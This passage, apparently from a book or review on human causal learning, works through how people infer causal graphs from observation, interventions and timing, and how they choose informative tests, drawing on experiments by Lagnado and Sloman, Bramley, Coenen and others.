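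The broken-link rule can be exactly right on the panel. With the usual rates, the probability that A is on and B is off is 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 if A causes B, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if B causes A. Each observation of A alone therefore divides the odds on A→B by 5, and each observation of B alone multiplies them by 5. The odds don't change when both lights are on or both are off. An ideal learner can infer the direction of the link just by counting how often each light appears alone and, as in the broken-link rule, favoring the one that does so less often as the cause.

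If A is the cause, B appears alone in 9% of observations and A appears alone in 1.8%, so the odds on the right answer grow by only about 12% per observation. Even someone who knows exactly what to count needs about 26 observations to get from even odds to 20 to 1 on which way a single arrow goes, compared with about eight to separate the common cause from the common effect.

### Where the rule fails

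The broken-link rule never gives a graph a better score for having an extra link, because adding a link can create broken links but never remove one. A graph with no links gets a perfect score on every data set. If A and B come on together five times and never separately, the rule scores a link and no link equally. The ideal learner favours a link by odds of about 37,000 to 1, because each coincidence is 8.2 times as probable with a link as without one.

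Under noisy-OR, when every link has the same strength, each broken link multiplies a graph's likelihood by 0.2. The rule captures this part of the likelihood exactly. But the likelihood also includes a factor for every light that is on, which is 0.1 if none of its causes is active and at least 0.82 if one is. The rule ignores these factors, so it gives a graph no credit for explaining why a light is on. It is enough for choosing between two directions for one link, or between graphs on a menu that all have the same number of links, but not for building a graph on a blank panel.

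Deverett and Kemp treat the rule as equivalent to the simplest of their models, which accepts any graph consistent with the data. This slightly favors the rule, because their model also requires a single root for every pattern, which excludes the empty graph as soon as two detectors come on together. Even with this requirement, the model fitted people's judgments worse than the model with probabilities and symmetry. It spread probability evenly over dozens of consistent graphs, while people agreed on a few.

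The rule also goes wrong when the cause is common, its effect is rare and the link between them is weak. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people smoke, and 20 of the smokers and two of the non-smokers have lung cancer. The link broke 180 times if smoking causes cancer, but only twice if cancer causes smoking, so counting broken links leads to the conclusion that lung cancer makes people smoke. The count worked on the panel because both lights had the same background rate, but the two rates in this example are very different.

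### Summaries, predictions and directions

In a 2024 experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, participants could look up correlations in charts instead of tracking the evidence one observation at a time. They saw pairs of candidate models of a four-variable system, described in words and drawn as graphs. Each model came with a recommendation about how much to invest, and participants' pay depended on following the right recommendation. To reject a wrong model, they had to work out which correlations it implied and find the chart, out of 18, that would check them.

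Three fifths of the participants consistently discarded the wrong models. They mostly checked whether a predicted correlation existed and rarely looked at the charts they would have needed to measure how strongly investment and payoff were related. Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90, made no difference, so the people who failed apparently did not lack motivation. A majority used observational data well even without a guarantee of a single root. Participants were given the candidate graphs and did not have to do the counting, so they only had to solve the logical part of the problem, which many people seem able to do.

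In another economics experiment, Frechette and colleagues (2024) had people study tables of three on-off variables, then took the tables away and asked them to predict one variable from the others with only their own notes to help. Their predictions were right 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing and 81% for the best possible use of the data. This is good evidence that people learn real regularities from observation, but weaker evidence that they learn the graph. A chain and the common cause equivalent to it support the same predictions as long as nobody intervenes, so people can predict well even if they have the arrows backwards.

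People can mistake the direction of causation even outside artificial puzzles. *Cause-effect perception in an object place task* describes an experiment in which people watched objects being put down and could learn what made them break. Weight and colour both influenced breakability, a common-effect structure. From observation alone, 76% of participants found the link between weight and breaking, 43% found the link between colour and breaking, and 95% recognised that weight and colour were independent. However, participants had substantial difficulty with the direction of causation.

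A learner can identify a common effect from observation alone if there are no hidden variables, and the main clue is that its two causes are unrelated. Nearly everyone in the experiment noticed that weight and colour were unrelated, but this was apparently not enough for them to work out the direction of the causal arrows.

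## What interventions add, and the part played by timing

An observer who knows exactly what to count needs to look at two linked lights about 26 times to be fairly sure which one is the cause. Someone who can switch the lights on usually needs two or three tests, because each time B lights after A is switched on, the result favours A→B by 8.2 to 1.

People gain from intervening, but much less than this arithmetic suggests. Part of their gain also seems to come from actions happening before their effects, a timing cue that the arithmetic doesn't include.

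### Watching compared with intervening

Steyvers and colleagues found that people learned causal structure better when they could intervene on the mind-reading aliens, which could have several explanations. Interventions can distinguish causal graphs that observation can't, they let people choose what to test, and they make the person's own action the first event.

Lagnado and Sloman ran a simpler comparison, in which 33 students each learned two systems, one about a rocket and one about perfume. They learned one by watching and the other by intervening. Both systems were chains. In the rocket version, a high temperature produced high pressure 80% of the time, high pressure launched the rocket 80% of the time, and neither effect occurred without its cause. The five graphs students could choose from were two chains, two common causes and one common effect.

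After watching, most students picked the common effect, in which temperature and pressure are separate causes of the launch. In that graph the two causes are independent, so both should have been high in about 10 of the 50 tests, but both were high in 20. Even with its best-fitting rates, the common effect makes these results over a billion times less probable than the chain does.

Intervening removed this bias, and the correct chain became the most common choice. But most students still chose something else, and their answers were statistically no different from random choices among the options. Their probability judgements improved more clearly. In this chain, once the pressure is known, temperature makes no difference to the probability of a launch. After intervening, 19 of the 33 students gave the launch the same probability with and without the temperature, compared with only 8 after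 watching.

The students' own interventions may also have confused them. Pressure is never high at a low temperature unless somebody sets it high. Students who set it high found the temperature low about half the time, and they later judged high pressure at low temperature to be about as likely as they had seen it, although the correct answer for the undisturbed system is zero. They may have forgotten to discount the tests in which they had set the pressure high, or they may have thought the question was about what they had seen.

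Timing may partly explain why observers so often chose the common effect. On each trial they saw the temperature and pressure first, then clicked to find out whether the rocket had launched. Lagnado and Sloman suspect that this order encouraged people to treat temperature and pressure as separate predictors of the launch.

### Better information or better timing

*The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) reports four experiments on why people learn causal structure better by intervening than by watching. Participants received noisy data about a causal chain in one of these two ways, then chose the graph most likely to have produced the data. In the first experiment, those who intervened were right more often. The second and third ruled out the explanation that intervening had given them better information. The fourth supported the temporal cue hypothesis, that people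 assume whatever changes after they act probably changed because they acted.

A simple rule of thumb works fairly well on the panel. The learner switches on each light once and draws an arrow from it to any other light that comes on. For the common cause B←A→C, this gets 2.2 of the three pairs right on average, compared with 1 for guessing. The learner doesn't need to know the rates or compare graphs.

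The rule does worse on a chain, where it gets 1.7 pairs right. Switching on A lights C 69% of the time, by way of B, so the learner usually draws a direct link from A to C that isn't there. Switching on A more often makes the rule favor A→C more strongly, and it ends at the fully connected graph. Someone who relies on the rule should therefore find most of the true links but keep adding shortcuts to chains.

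### Choosing one's own tests

People who intervene usually choose what to test, and this can help even when the timing is the same. In one experiment, 34 students studied systems of four lights whose links worked 80% of the time. No light came on by itself. Half of the students pressed buttons to switch lights on and could cover any light with a bucket to remove it from the system, which made controlled interventions possible. Each of the others watched an animated scientist repeat the tests chosen by one student in the first group, with identical results. The animation showed which button the scientist was about to press, so the watchers also saw every action before its effects.

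Afterwards, all the students answered twelve yes-or-no questions about each system, covering every possible link in each direction. Those who had chosen the tests got all twelve right for 54% of the systems, compared with 29% for those who had watched.

Pressing buttons might hold people's attention better than watching an animation. A second experiment tested this with 48 students, half of whom were told to press the buttons in a sequence that another student had chosen. These students got 20% of the systems completely right, compared with 49% for the students who chose their own sequence.

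An ideal learner would do equally well choosing tests or watching someone else's, because the data are the same. The likely difference is that people who choose a test have a hypothesis in mind and know what each result would mean for it. Someone who suspects that A affects D only through B will cover B, press A and look at D. A student who watches or copies that test may be wondering about a different link. In the first experiment, students who ran a larger share of these critical tests tended to score higher on three of the four systems, but those who watched the same tests showed no such pattern.

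A sensible order of tests can make up for some of this. In a third experiment, 24 students watched 40 tests that the researchers had fixed in advance. Sometimes the scientist switched on every light eight times and then ran the controlled tests, and sometimes the same 40 tests came in random order. Students got 85% of the systems completely right after the structured sequence and 60% after the random one. They could take notes, but few copied the results into a table, so the structured order may also have been easier to remember.

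Choosing one's own interventions doesn't always help. In their 2004 experiments, Lagnado and Sloman found no difference between people who chose their interventions and people who followed instructions. Fewer than 20% of either group picked the right graph. Events in that system could also happen spontaneously, and the task may have been too hard for a difference to appear.

### What changes at the moment of an action

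The temporal cue is reliable only if nothing else changes when the person acts. In *Connecting Causal Events*, Rottman and Keil (2010) tested whether people assume this. Their 20 participants followed instructions to switch three light bulbs on and off, 24 times for each system. The links never failed, and a bulb with no cause in the graph was on half the time.

Each system came in two versions, with the same 24 tests in different orders. In the useful order, a bulb kept its state from one test to the next unless the participant or one of its causes changed it. In the misleading order, bulbs often changed just as the participant acted, even though the action had not affected them. With the chain A→B→C, for example, the participant switched C off and saw A and B go off at the same moment.

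An ideal learner that treats the tests as independent reaches the same posterior from the useful and misleading orders. For all five graphs in the experiment, however, people identified more causal relations correctly in the useful order, and in the misleading order they scored below the 3 out of 6 expected from guessing. They still often found the true links, but they added false ones, many of them running in both directions.

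Comparing each test with the last is tempting because it can make a single test much more informative. Suppose the participant switches A on and B comes on too. If the tests are independent, an unrelated B would be on half the time anyway, so this favours a link by only 2 to 1. If instead the bulbs hold their state, and an unrelated bulb changes between tests only 5% of the time, seeing B change together with A favours a link by 20 to 1. That is as much evidence as four or five independent tests would give, as long as the bulbs really are that stable.

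People can reasonably expect three bulbs on a screen to stay as they are until something acts on them, because most things they tinker with, such as a car engine, do. That expectation is harder to justify when every test involves a new subject, so Rottman and Keil ran a second experiment in which 16 students switched hormones on and off in amoebas. In some problems the students tested the same amoeba throughout, and in others they got a new one for each test.

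The order of the tests still mattered with fresh amoebas, though less. Students who got fresh amoebas in the misleading order did no better than chance, even though the 24 results were enough to identify the graph if treated as independent tests. They had partly set aside the habit of comparing each test with the last, but seem to have had no effective way of using the frequencies instead. In the useful order, students may have had some reason to keep the habit, because hormone levels stayed the same across long runs of supposedly unrelated amoebas.

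Participants also made the error that the rule of thumb predicts for chains. Even in the useful order, 18 of the 20 people in the light-bulb experiment added a direct link from A to C. Switching A always changed C, but to see that the link was unnecessary, they had to notice that A made no difference to C in tests where they had set B themselves.

### When order and frequency disagree

In all of these experiments the effects appeared together, so the only timing cue was that the action came first. When effects appear one after another, people have a stronger cue, which they tend to trust too much. *Time in Causal Structure Learning*, by Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, describes a 2006 experiment by Lagnado and Sloman in which people watched a virus spread through a computer network several times and tried to work out which computers were connected. People preferred graphs that matched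 the order in which the computers showed the infection, even when the pattern of which computers caught it together pointed to a different graph.

McCormack, Frosch and colleagues (2015) found the same preference in children and adults, who judged whether a three-part mechanical system was a chain or a common cause. When the order of events conflicted with the statistics, participants of all ages relied on the order. In a second experiment, participants watched someone else intervene on a version of the system that never failed, and still found the temporal pattern easier to use than the statistical information from the interventions.

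A third experiment removed the temporal pattern and left only the results of the interventions. Children of six and seven could then recognise a chain, but younger children could not, and even the older ones had difficulty with the common cause. McCormack and colleagues suggest that statistics may demand more processing than order does, though they also allow that children may inherently prefer temporal information. The difficulty with the common cause shows that the older children did not make full use of the interventions. A learner who fully understood them would conclude that two parts have no link between them if changing either one does not affect the other.

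In McCormack and Burns, *Temporal information and children's and adults' causal inferences*, an event A was followed by B and C, either together or one after the other. This difference in timing changed the causal judgements of adults and of six- and seven-year-olds, but not those of four-year-olds. It also changed adults' judgements about what would happen if someone intervened on the system, but not those of the six- and seven-year-olds. Children of that age may therefore draw a conclusion about causes from timing without using it to predict what an action would do.

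The order of events can mislead learners about causal structure because links can take different times to work. In the common cause B←A→C, if the link to B takes one second and the link to C takes two, the events always occur in the order A, B, C, as they would in the chain A→B→C. A learner can still tell the two graphs apart, but only by looking at how the intervals between events vary.

### Telling a chain from a common cause by its intervals

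When the delay between A and B varies from run to run, timing can help distinguish the chain A→B→C from the common cause B←A→C. In the chain, a late B makes C late too. In the common cause, C's timing depends directly on A, so a late B doesn't help the learner predict when C will come. In Bramley and colleagues' third experiment, 104 students had only this timing evidence to tell the two graphs apart. They clicked on A and watched B and C light up 12 times, then divided 100 points between the graphs according to how likely they thought each was.

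The devices differed in how steady their links were. The delay settings imply these standard deviations, in thousandths of a second:

| Device | From A to B | From B to C | From A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, steady second link | 447 | 32 | 448 |
| Chain, variable second link | 447 | 447 | 632 |
| Common cause, steady link to C | 447 | 452 | 63 |
| Common cause, variable link to C | 447 | 775 | 632 |

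In every device, B came about one second after A on average, and C about two seconds after A. The steady versions should be easy to tell apart, because C follows B by almost exactly one second each time in the steady chain, while in the steady common cause C follows A by almost exactly two seconds, regardless of when B occurs.

Students could tell the graphs apart, but slowly. After six runs, they gave the chain about 10 points more when it was the true graph than when the common cause was. The difference grew to 22 points after 12 runs, and to 34 after they had seen a diagram of all 12 timelines side by side. A Bayesian model given neither the average delays nor their variability reached high confidence about the steady devices after only a few runs.

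The students stayed at chance on the steady common cause until they saw the diagram, even though it is one of the two easiest devices for the model. Bramley and colleagues tested several simpler measures and found that people's answers before the diagram depended mostly on how much the gap between B and C varied. By that measure, the steady common cause (452) is almost identical to the variable chain (447), and the variable common cause (775) is the least chain-like of the four devices. The students seem to have first assumed a chain, because the events came in that order, and abandoned it only if the gap between successive events varied too much. Once the regression included the simpler measures, the Bayesian model's predictions added nothing to it.

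A fourth experiment repeated these problems with 60 online participants, whose average answers correlated with the students' at 0.98. It also added devices in which the delay between A and B was nearly constant. If B is never unusually late, it can't make C late, so the model has little evidence to distinguish a chain from a common cause. People mostly favoured the chain for these devices, but were undecided about one very erratic common cause.

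People rely even more on order when they see an event only once. In Bramley and colleagues' first experiment, 31 participants watched a single replayable clip in which A lit first, C lit a second later, and B lit somewhere in between. A learner who expects all links to take a similar time should suspect that A and B jointly cause C if B lights 50 milliseconds after A, and that A causes both B and C if B lights 50 milliseconds before C. People moved some of their points in these directions, but the chain, in which A causes B and B causes C, remained their most common answer at every position of B between A and C. A model that used only order fitted 22 participants best, and a model that also used the intervals fitted the other 9 best.

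More people used the intervals when they saw several clips per device. In the second experiment, the interval model matched 24 of 40 participants better and the order model matched 15 better. Some people were sensitive to both kinds of evidence and others to only one, so a group average describes few individuals.

### Intervening in real time

Outside the laboratory, actions and timing usually come together. *Intervening in time* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2019) argues that human learners do not treat them separately, and that researchers have done so because the two kinds of evidence come from different kinds of dataset. Testing the claim about learners requires a task in which people act on a system that keeps running while they think.

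In *Active causal structure learning in continuous time* (Gong, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2023), 74 participants had 45 seconds to study each device, which had three or four components, and could activate a component up to six times. An active component set off each of its effects 90% of the time, after about a second and a half, and no component came on by itself. Unlike an intervention on the panel, activating a component did not cut it off from its causes, so other components could set it off again moments later. Half of the devices contained loops, in which activity could keep circulating until a link failed.

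Real-time events make it easier to tell a chain from a fully connected graph, which on the panel takes a controlled intervention or many simple ones. Activating A in the chain A→B→C lights C once, but in the fully connected device it normally lights C twice, first through the direct link and then through B. Only 15% of participants in the real-time setting added a direct A→C link to the three-part chain, compared with 18 out of 20 with Rottman and Keil's bulbs. The experiments differ in other ways too, but being able to see whether C lights a second time is probably a good part of the reason.

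Participants still tended to read order as causation. For the three-part common cause, 18% of them drew a chain that started from the same component and linked the two effects in one order or the other. Nobody drew the three-part chain as a common cause.

Participants had four options for each pair (no link, a link either way, or links both ways), so guessing gets 25% right. They got 67% right on devices without loops and 51% on devices with them. Given the same evidence, an ideal learner got 93% and 98%. Loops made the task harder for people but slightly easier for the ideal learner, which can learn from each of the many events a loop produces.

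People's trouble with loops is understandable given how much computation loops require. To judge a graph, the ideal learner has to consider every way the events could have caused one another. If A and B each fire once and C then fires twice, the common-effect graph A→C←B allows two explanations, since either A or B could have caused C's first firing. Six events on a device with a modest number of links can allow twelve explanations. About 5% of the trials allowed more than a thousand trillion, and the researchers left those trials out of the ideal learner's score because they couldn't do the computation for them.

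Looped devices produced 0.79 events per second, compared with 0.22 for loop-free devices. People who generated more closely spaced events on looped devices were less accurate, but this relationship did not appear on loop-free ones. The most successful participants generated evidence that was informative to the ideal learner but sparse enough to follow.

People seem to control the density of events deliberately, at least to some extent. They waited 9.4 seconds on average between activations on looped devices and 5.5 seconds on devices without loops, and they used fewer of their six activations on the looped devices (4.1 against 5.3). They also tended to act when few effects of their earlier actions were still to come. An ideal learner nearly always benefits from more events, so waiting for the system to settle only makes sense for someone who finds a crowded record hard to interpret.

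In a second experiment, 95 new participants could also block a component, which stopped it from firing until they unblocked it. Blocking lets people run controlled tests and quieten a loop. Accuracy was almost the same as before, at 65% on devices without loops and 52% on devices with them. However, the second experiment included some more densely linked devices, which may have hidden a benefit of blocking. Participants did best, at 77%, on devices with no links.

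In many real systems, variables such as temperatures, prices and hormone levels change continuously instead of producing separate events. *Less is more* reports that people can learn the structure of such systems by intervening on them, and uses computational models to investigate how. Participants intervened systematically. They concentrated on what changed during their interventions and on the variables directly downstream of the one they were moving, and ignored most of the rest.

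A learner who follows this strategy ignores almost half of the data but is about as accurate as one who uses all of it. The same focus on whatever follows an action works much less well on the panel, where it leaves a false direct link in every chain. A variable that moves continuously gives the learner more information than a light that is either on or off. Following the changes as they spread can reveal whether the last variable in a chain responds directly or only after the middle one has moved.

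## How people choose which variable to test

A participant at the panel can fix each light on, fix it off or leave it free, which gives 27 possible tests. Eight of these fix all three lights, so they reveal nothing about the wires. The other 19 vary widely in how much they are likely to reveal, and the best one depends on what the participant already believes. To judge how well people choose, researchers need to score the value of each test.

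### Three measures of a test's value

The ideal learner can't know a test's result in advance, so it computes the posterior that would follow from each possible result and assigns each posterior a value. The test's expected gain is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each result, minus the value of the learner's present beliefs.

In *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, Bramley and colleagues compared three ways of valuing a posterior. Probability gain uses the probability of the most probable graph, so it suits a learner who wants the best chance of getting the whole graph right. Utility gain uses the payment the learner can expect for its best answer, which in their experiment depended on the number of correct pairs. Information gain uses the learner's uncertainty about all the graphs together, as measured by Shannon entropy:

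H = Σ P(g) × log₂(1 / P(g))

The sum is over the candidate graphs, and entropy is measured in bits. Entropy is 0 if the learner is certain of the graph, 1 bit with two equally probable graphs, and 1.58 bits with three. Information gain is the expected decrease in entropy.

In the earlier worked example, the chain A→B→C, the common cause B←A→C and the fully connected graph each have a probability of one third, so the starting entropy is 1.58 bits. The learner considers switching A on and holding B off. C has a 42% chance of staying off, which would leave the chain at 71%, the other two graphs at 14% each, and the entropy at 1.15 bits. C has a 58% chance of turning on, which would leave the chain at 6%, the other two at 47% each, and the entropy at 1.26 bits. The expected entropy after the test is therefore 1.21 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.37 bits.

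The same calculation for other tests gives these values:

| Test | Information gain (bits) | Probability gain (percentage points) | Utility gain (correct pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on, B held off | 0.37 | 24 | 0.18 |
| B on, A held off | 0.37 | 24 | 0.18 |
| B on, others free | 0.34 | 22 | 0.16 |
| A on, others free | 0.10 | 8 | 0.03 |
| Watching only | 0.04 | 3 | 0.02 |
| A and B both on | 0.03 | 5 | 0 |
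| C on, others free | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three graphs contain the link A→B, so the learner can tell them apart only by how C responds. Seeing C gives 0.37 bits of information when exactly one of A and B is on, about 0.03 bits when both are on, and none when neither is on. Switching A on by itself gains little because B also comes on in 82% of tests. Switching B on by itself does nearly as well as a controlled test because A stays off 90% of the time. Switching C on is useless because C has no effects in any of the three graphs.

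The measures rank the same tests best here and differ only on the poor ones. Switching A and B on together has a utility gain of zero, because the fully connected graph remains the answer with the highest expected payment whatever C does. This holds even if C stays off and the graph's probability drops to 9%, because it matches each rival graph on two pairs of variables.

The measures differ more later in learning. After the three tests in the earlier example, the chain had a probability of 92%. One more controlled test would gain 0.14 bits of information, but its probability gain and utility gain are both zero, because the chain would still be the best answer, at 58%, even if C lit up. No other single test could change the answer either. A learner who considered only probability or payment, one test at a time, would have no reason to prefer one test over another, even though the chain would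 no longer be the best answer if C lit up in two controlled tests in a row.

Studies of other kinds of question had supported more than one measure. Bramley and colleagues cite a 2010 classification experiment by Nelson and colleagues in which people's questions matched probability gain better than information gain. They also cite 1988 work by Baron and colleagues, which found that people often choose the more informative question even when its answer could not change their decision.

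The best test also depends on how many graphs are still possible. If all 25 loop-free graphs are equally probable, switching A on and leaving the others free gains 0.80 bits, while switching A on with B held off gains only 0.38. The simple test leaves two lights free to respond, so it gives evidence about more of the possible links. The order is reversed in the table because the learner there had already narrowed the possibilities to three graphs that switching on A alone can hardly distinguish. An efficient learner should therefore start with simple interventions and move to controlled ones as it rules out graphs. The learners that Bramley and colleagues simulated did this whichever measure they used. After six tests, the information-gain learner chose a controlled intervention about half the time.

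### Looking for the effects one expects

Psychologists who study how people discover rules have long noticed a different habit. Asked to find a hidden rule by proposing examples, people tend to propose ones that should fit the rule they have in mind, and much less often ones that would expose it as wrong. Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, worked out what this habit would look like for causal graphs. Their positive test strategy gives each variable a score:

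score of X = the largest value, over the candidate graphs, of (links that activity can travel along from X) / (all links in the graph)

In the three-graph example, A scores 1 because activity from A can travel along every link of every graph. B scores 1/2 because, in the chain, activity from B can travel along one of the two links. C scores 0. Someone who follows the strategy therefore switches on A, which gains 0.10 bits, even though switching on B would gain 0.34.

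People may use this strategy because it is easy to carry out. They only have to look at one graph at a time and find the variable with the most downstream of it. To compute information gain, they would have to imagine what each test would do under every graph and then compare the results.

An older model, like the positive test strategy, predicts that people will test the variable at the top of the graph. Steyvers and colleagues had participants choose a single variable to set. In one of their models, people choose the test that best distinguishes their current graph from a graph with no links. If a learner's current guess is the chain A→B→C and they give the two graphs equal probability, they gain 0.50 bits of information by switching on A, 0.42 by switching on B and only 0.04 by switching on C.

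This way of choosing tests also leads learners away from a test they may badly need. With A on and B held off, C should stay dark both in the chain and in the graph with no links, so by this measure the test provides no information. Yet it is the best way to find out whether the chain is missing a direct link from A to C. A learner who instead drew the fully connected graph would also prefer switching on A alone (0.70 bits) to the controlled test (0.42 bits), and would probably see B and C light up as predicted. This could help explain why people so often add a false direct link to a chain and then keep it.

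Coenen and colleagues describe the best-fitting model from that study slightly differently, as comparing the learner's favourite graph with its subgraphs, which are the graphs left after removing some of its links. In this version, a learner who favours the fully connected graph would see some point in the controlled test, because the chain is one of its subgraphs, but a learner who favours the chain would still see none.

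In either version, the learner maximises information gain over a very short list of graphs, so whether a choice looks biased depends on which graphs the researcher thinks the person was considering. Coenen and colleagues avoided this problem by showing participants the whole list on the screen.

### Computer chips with two possible diagrams

In their first experiment, Coenen and colleagues showed 105 online participants a series of computer chips, each with three components. Two possible wiring diagrams, one of them correct, stayed visible above each chip. Links worked 80% of the time, and no component came on by itself. Participants clicked on a component to switch it on, saw what else came on, repeated this as often as they liked and then picked a diagram. They could earn a bonus of up to a dollar on one randomly chosen chip, minus ten cents for every intervention on it, so a well-chosen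 first test could increase their bonus.

Suppose the diagrams are the chain A→B→C and the common cause B←A→C. A learner using the positive test strategy would choose A, which scores 1. Under these rules, switching on A gains only 0.12 bits, because B comes on in 80% of cases, and the result is then equally probable under both diagrams. Switching on B gains 0.61 bits. If C comes on, the chain must be right, since B has no effects in the common cause.

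The experiment used 27 pairs of diagrams. Participants chose the correct diagram 87% of the time and made 1.56 interventions per chip on average, usually just one, so the researchers analysed only the first. They fitted a model in which each component's value to the participant was a weighted average of its two scores:

value = θ × information gain + (1 − θ) × positive test score

Participants were more likely to click on components with higher values, though their choices were somewhat noisy. A person with a weight θ of 1 only maximises information, and one with a weight of 0 only follows the positive test strategy.

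Neither strategy alone explained people's choices. Each fitted some pairs of diagrams well and others badly, while a mixture of the two made plausible predictions for all 27 pairs. Many individuals had intermediate weights, so the mixture did not result from averaging two groups that each used a single strategy.

People with higher weights on information gain picked the correct diagram more often (correlation 0.44), as expected, since their tests were more informative. They were also better at choosing the diagram their results favoured (0.40), which suggests that choosing good tests and making good use of the results draw on some common ability or effort.

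One reason to rely on the positive test strategy is that it cost little in this experiment. An ideal reader of the results who took one test per chip would have been right 85% of the time with the positive test strategy and 92% with information gain. The second experiment changed this cost. It gave 122 new participants 20 chips with four components, followed by 20 of the three-component problems from the first experiment on which the strategies disagree. Half of the design used four-component chips on which the positive test strategy usually gives ambiguous results, and the other half used chips on which it does almost no harm:

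| Problems | Correct after one test, positive test strategy | Correct after one test, information gain |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 85% | 92% |
| Second experiment, costly set | 62% | 91% |
| Second experiment, harmless set | 93% | 95% |

People who had started with the costly set chose more discriminating tests on the later problems, which were the same for both groups. The 95% interval for the difference in average weight excluded zero. Participants in both groups chose the correct diagram 88% of the time.

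This is good evidence that the positive test strategy is not a fixed bias. Participants could choose discriminating tests, and they did so more often once they had learned from experience that the easier strategy forced them to guess. The first experiment had seemed close to ideal for encouraging people to maximize information gain, because it had only two hypotheses, both on screen, and a charge for every wasted test, yet people still used the mixture. Apparently a loss of seven percentage points was too small to make the extra thinking worthwhile.

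If people use the positive test strategy to save mental effort, they should use it more under time pressure. Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2015) tested this in the third experiment of *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, and people did shift towards that strategy. The researchers concluded that people select a strategy by weighing how well they expect it to work against how much mental effort it takes.

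People may also bring the strategy to the laboratory as a habit from everyday life. Coenen and colleagues point out that it works well when hypotheses are sparse, with each predicting a few distinctive effects, because any effect that occurs is then evidence for one particular hypothesis. Someone who has mostly faced such problems would have had little reason to try another strategy.

### Changes with age

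Nussenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (*Causal intervention strategies change across adolescence*, 2019) used the same kind of chip to find out when people acquire the discriminating strategy. Two earlier studies had found that children aged five to eight often chose tests to get positive evidence for a single hypothesis, but each child had solved only a few problems. Nussenbaum and colleagues gave 90 people aged 7 to 25 40 puzzles each, half with three components and half with four. On every puzzle the two strategies favoured different components. Participants could click only once per puzzle, then chose a diagram and rated their confidence. They got no feedback until the end.

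The weight on information gain rose with age through childhood and adolescence and levelled off towards adulthood. Choices also became less noisy with age, though the evidence for that was weaker. The two changes seem to be separate, because people with noisier choices did not reliably favour the positive test strategy more than others did. Nearly everyone, including the adults, used a mixture of information gain and the positive test strategy.

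A discriminating test is useful only to someone who can interpret the result. Older participants picked diagrams that were more probable given what they had seen, but that could be because they had chosen better tests. Nussenbaum and colleagues therefore measured how closely each person's confidence followed the actual probability that the chosen diagram was right. This sensitivity to evidence also improved through childhood and early adolescence, and at any given age, people with more of it put more weight on information gain. The result fits the correlation Coenen and colleagues found in adults between choosing tests and interpreting their results, and it is likewise unclear which skill leads to the other.

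People of all ages used more discriminating tests in the second half of the puzzles than in the first, and those most sensitive to the evidence changed the most. No one told them whether their answers were right, so they must have judged for themselves how useful their tests had been. Nussenbaum and colleagues had expected older participants to learn faster within the task but found no sign of this. The noise in choices fell more between the two halves for younger participants than for older ones.

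School science lessons teach pupils to control variables, which might account for some of the improvement with age. Nussenbaum and colleagues doubt that lessons account for all of it, because the change was gradual and participants improved during the task without instruction. They also suggest that children may be able to use the discriminating strategy but prefer several easy tests to one that takes thought. That preference would be reasonable when tests are quick and easy to run. In this experiment participants could not run a second test, so a child with that preference would have looked worse than usual.

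### What people choose from all 27 tests

Two diagrams and one click make choices easy to analyse, but most causal learning starts with far more possibilities. In *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, Bramley and colleagues let 139 people use any of the 27 tests on the panel. The table compares their choices with those of the simulated learner that maximised information gain:

| Type of test | Number among the 27 | People | Learner maximising information |
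|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: one light on, others free | 3 | 74% | 68% |
| Controlled: one on, one held off | 6 | 7.4% | 30% |
| Two lights on, one free | 3 | 10% | 2% |
| All three lights fixed | 8 | about 7% | 0% |
| Watching, or only holding lights off | 7 | about 3% | 0% |

People's heavy use of simple interventions is sensible up to a point, since someone clicking at random would choose one only 11% of the time. But people ran controlled tests only about a quarter as often as the ideal learner, and 54 of the 139 participants never ran one.

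When people did run controlled tests, they tended to run them at the right times. The proportion of controlled tests rose over the 12 tests, as it did for the simulated learners, and was higher when the hidden graph was a chain or fully connected, where controlled tests are most needed. People who ran controlled tests were also more likely to leave the false direct link out of a chain.

Bramley and colleagues suggest that people ran few controlled tests partly because they learned more slowly than the ideal learner. Simple tests are about twice as useful as controlled ones while many graphs still seem possible, so a slower learner should keep running them for longer. On this view, people may choose tests reasonably given what they believe, and fall short mainly in what they conclude from earlier tests.

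That excuse does not apply to the tests in the last three rows of the table. The information-maximising learner occasionally switched on two lights at once, but mostly late in a problem. People did it just as often early on, and those who did it most had lower scores. People also fixed all three lights nearly as often as they ran controlled tests. Some participants in the first version of the experiment had misunderstood the task, which may be one reason they fixed all three. Others may have wanted to see what their own graph looked like with everything lit.

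### Information, probability or payment

To find out what people were trying to achieve, Bramley and colleagues fitted models to each person's sequence of tests and answers. This was possible because the best test differed often enough across the three measures. It differed between information gain and probability gain on 39% of the occasions when participants had to choose, between information gain and utility gain on 36%, and between probability gain and utility gain on 19%.

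Among models with perfect memory, the one that maximised information gain best fitted 117 of the 139 people, including almost all the high scorers. Only a handful seemed to be maximising their payment or their chance of a perfect answer, even though they were being paid.

Part of this advantage may arise because, as described earlier, probability gain and utility gain drop to zero for every test once one graph is well ahead. A model built on either measure then predicts that people will choose at random, which they don't. Bramley and colleagues' two-step models help test this explanation, because a learner who looks two tests ahead can still see a reason to continue testing. Looking two tests ahead improved the fit of both the probability and utility models, but they still fitted worse than the information model that looked only one test ahead, so the zeros cannot fully explain the advantage.

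The two-step models also tested whether people plan ahead. They fitted only six participants best, and these averaged 7.5 points out of 15, so Bramley and colleagues concluded that the six resembled planners only by accident. But looking ahead barely improves scores in this task, so people who could plan may well not have bothered.

It is less certain that forgetful learners prefer information over payment. When the models allow for forgetting, beliefs stay more evenly spread over the graphs, so nearly the same tests score highest on all three measures.

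Simple rules can reproduce much of the same behaviour without calculating expected gain. Bramley and colleagues tried the rule of thumb described earlier, which draws an arrow from each switched-on light to whatever lights up, and a second rule that occasionally adds a controlled test and removes an arrow if the free light stays dark. When the two rules were compared only with each other and with random choice, the first fitted 61 people best and the second fitted 49. Those 49 people ran controlled tests 8.8% of the time and did slightly better than the others, who ran them 1.3% of the time.

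### One question at a time

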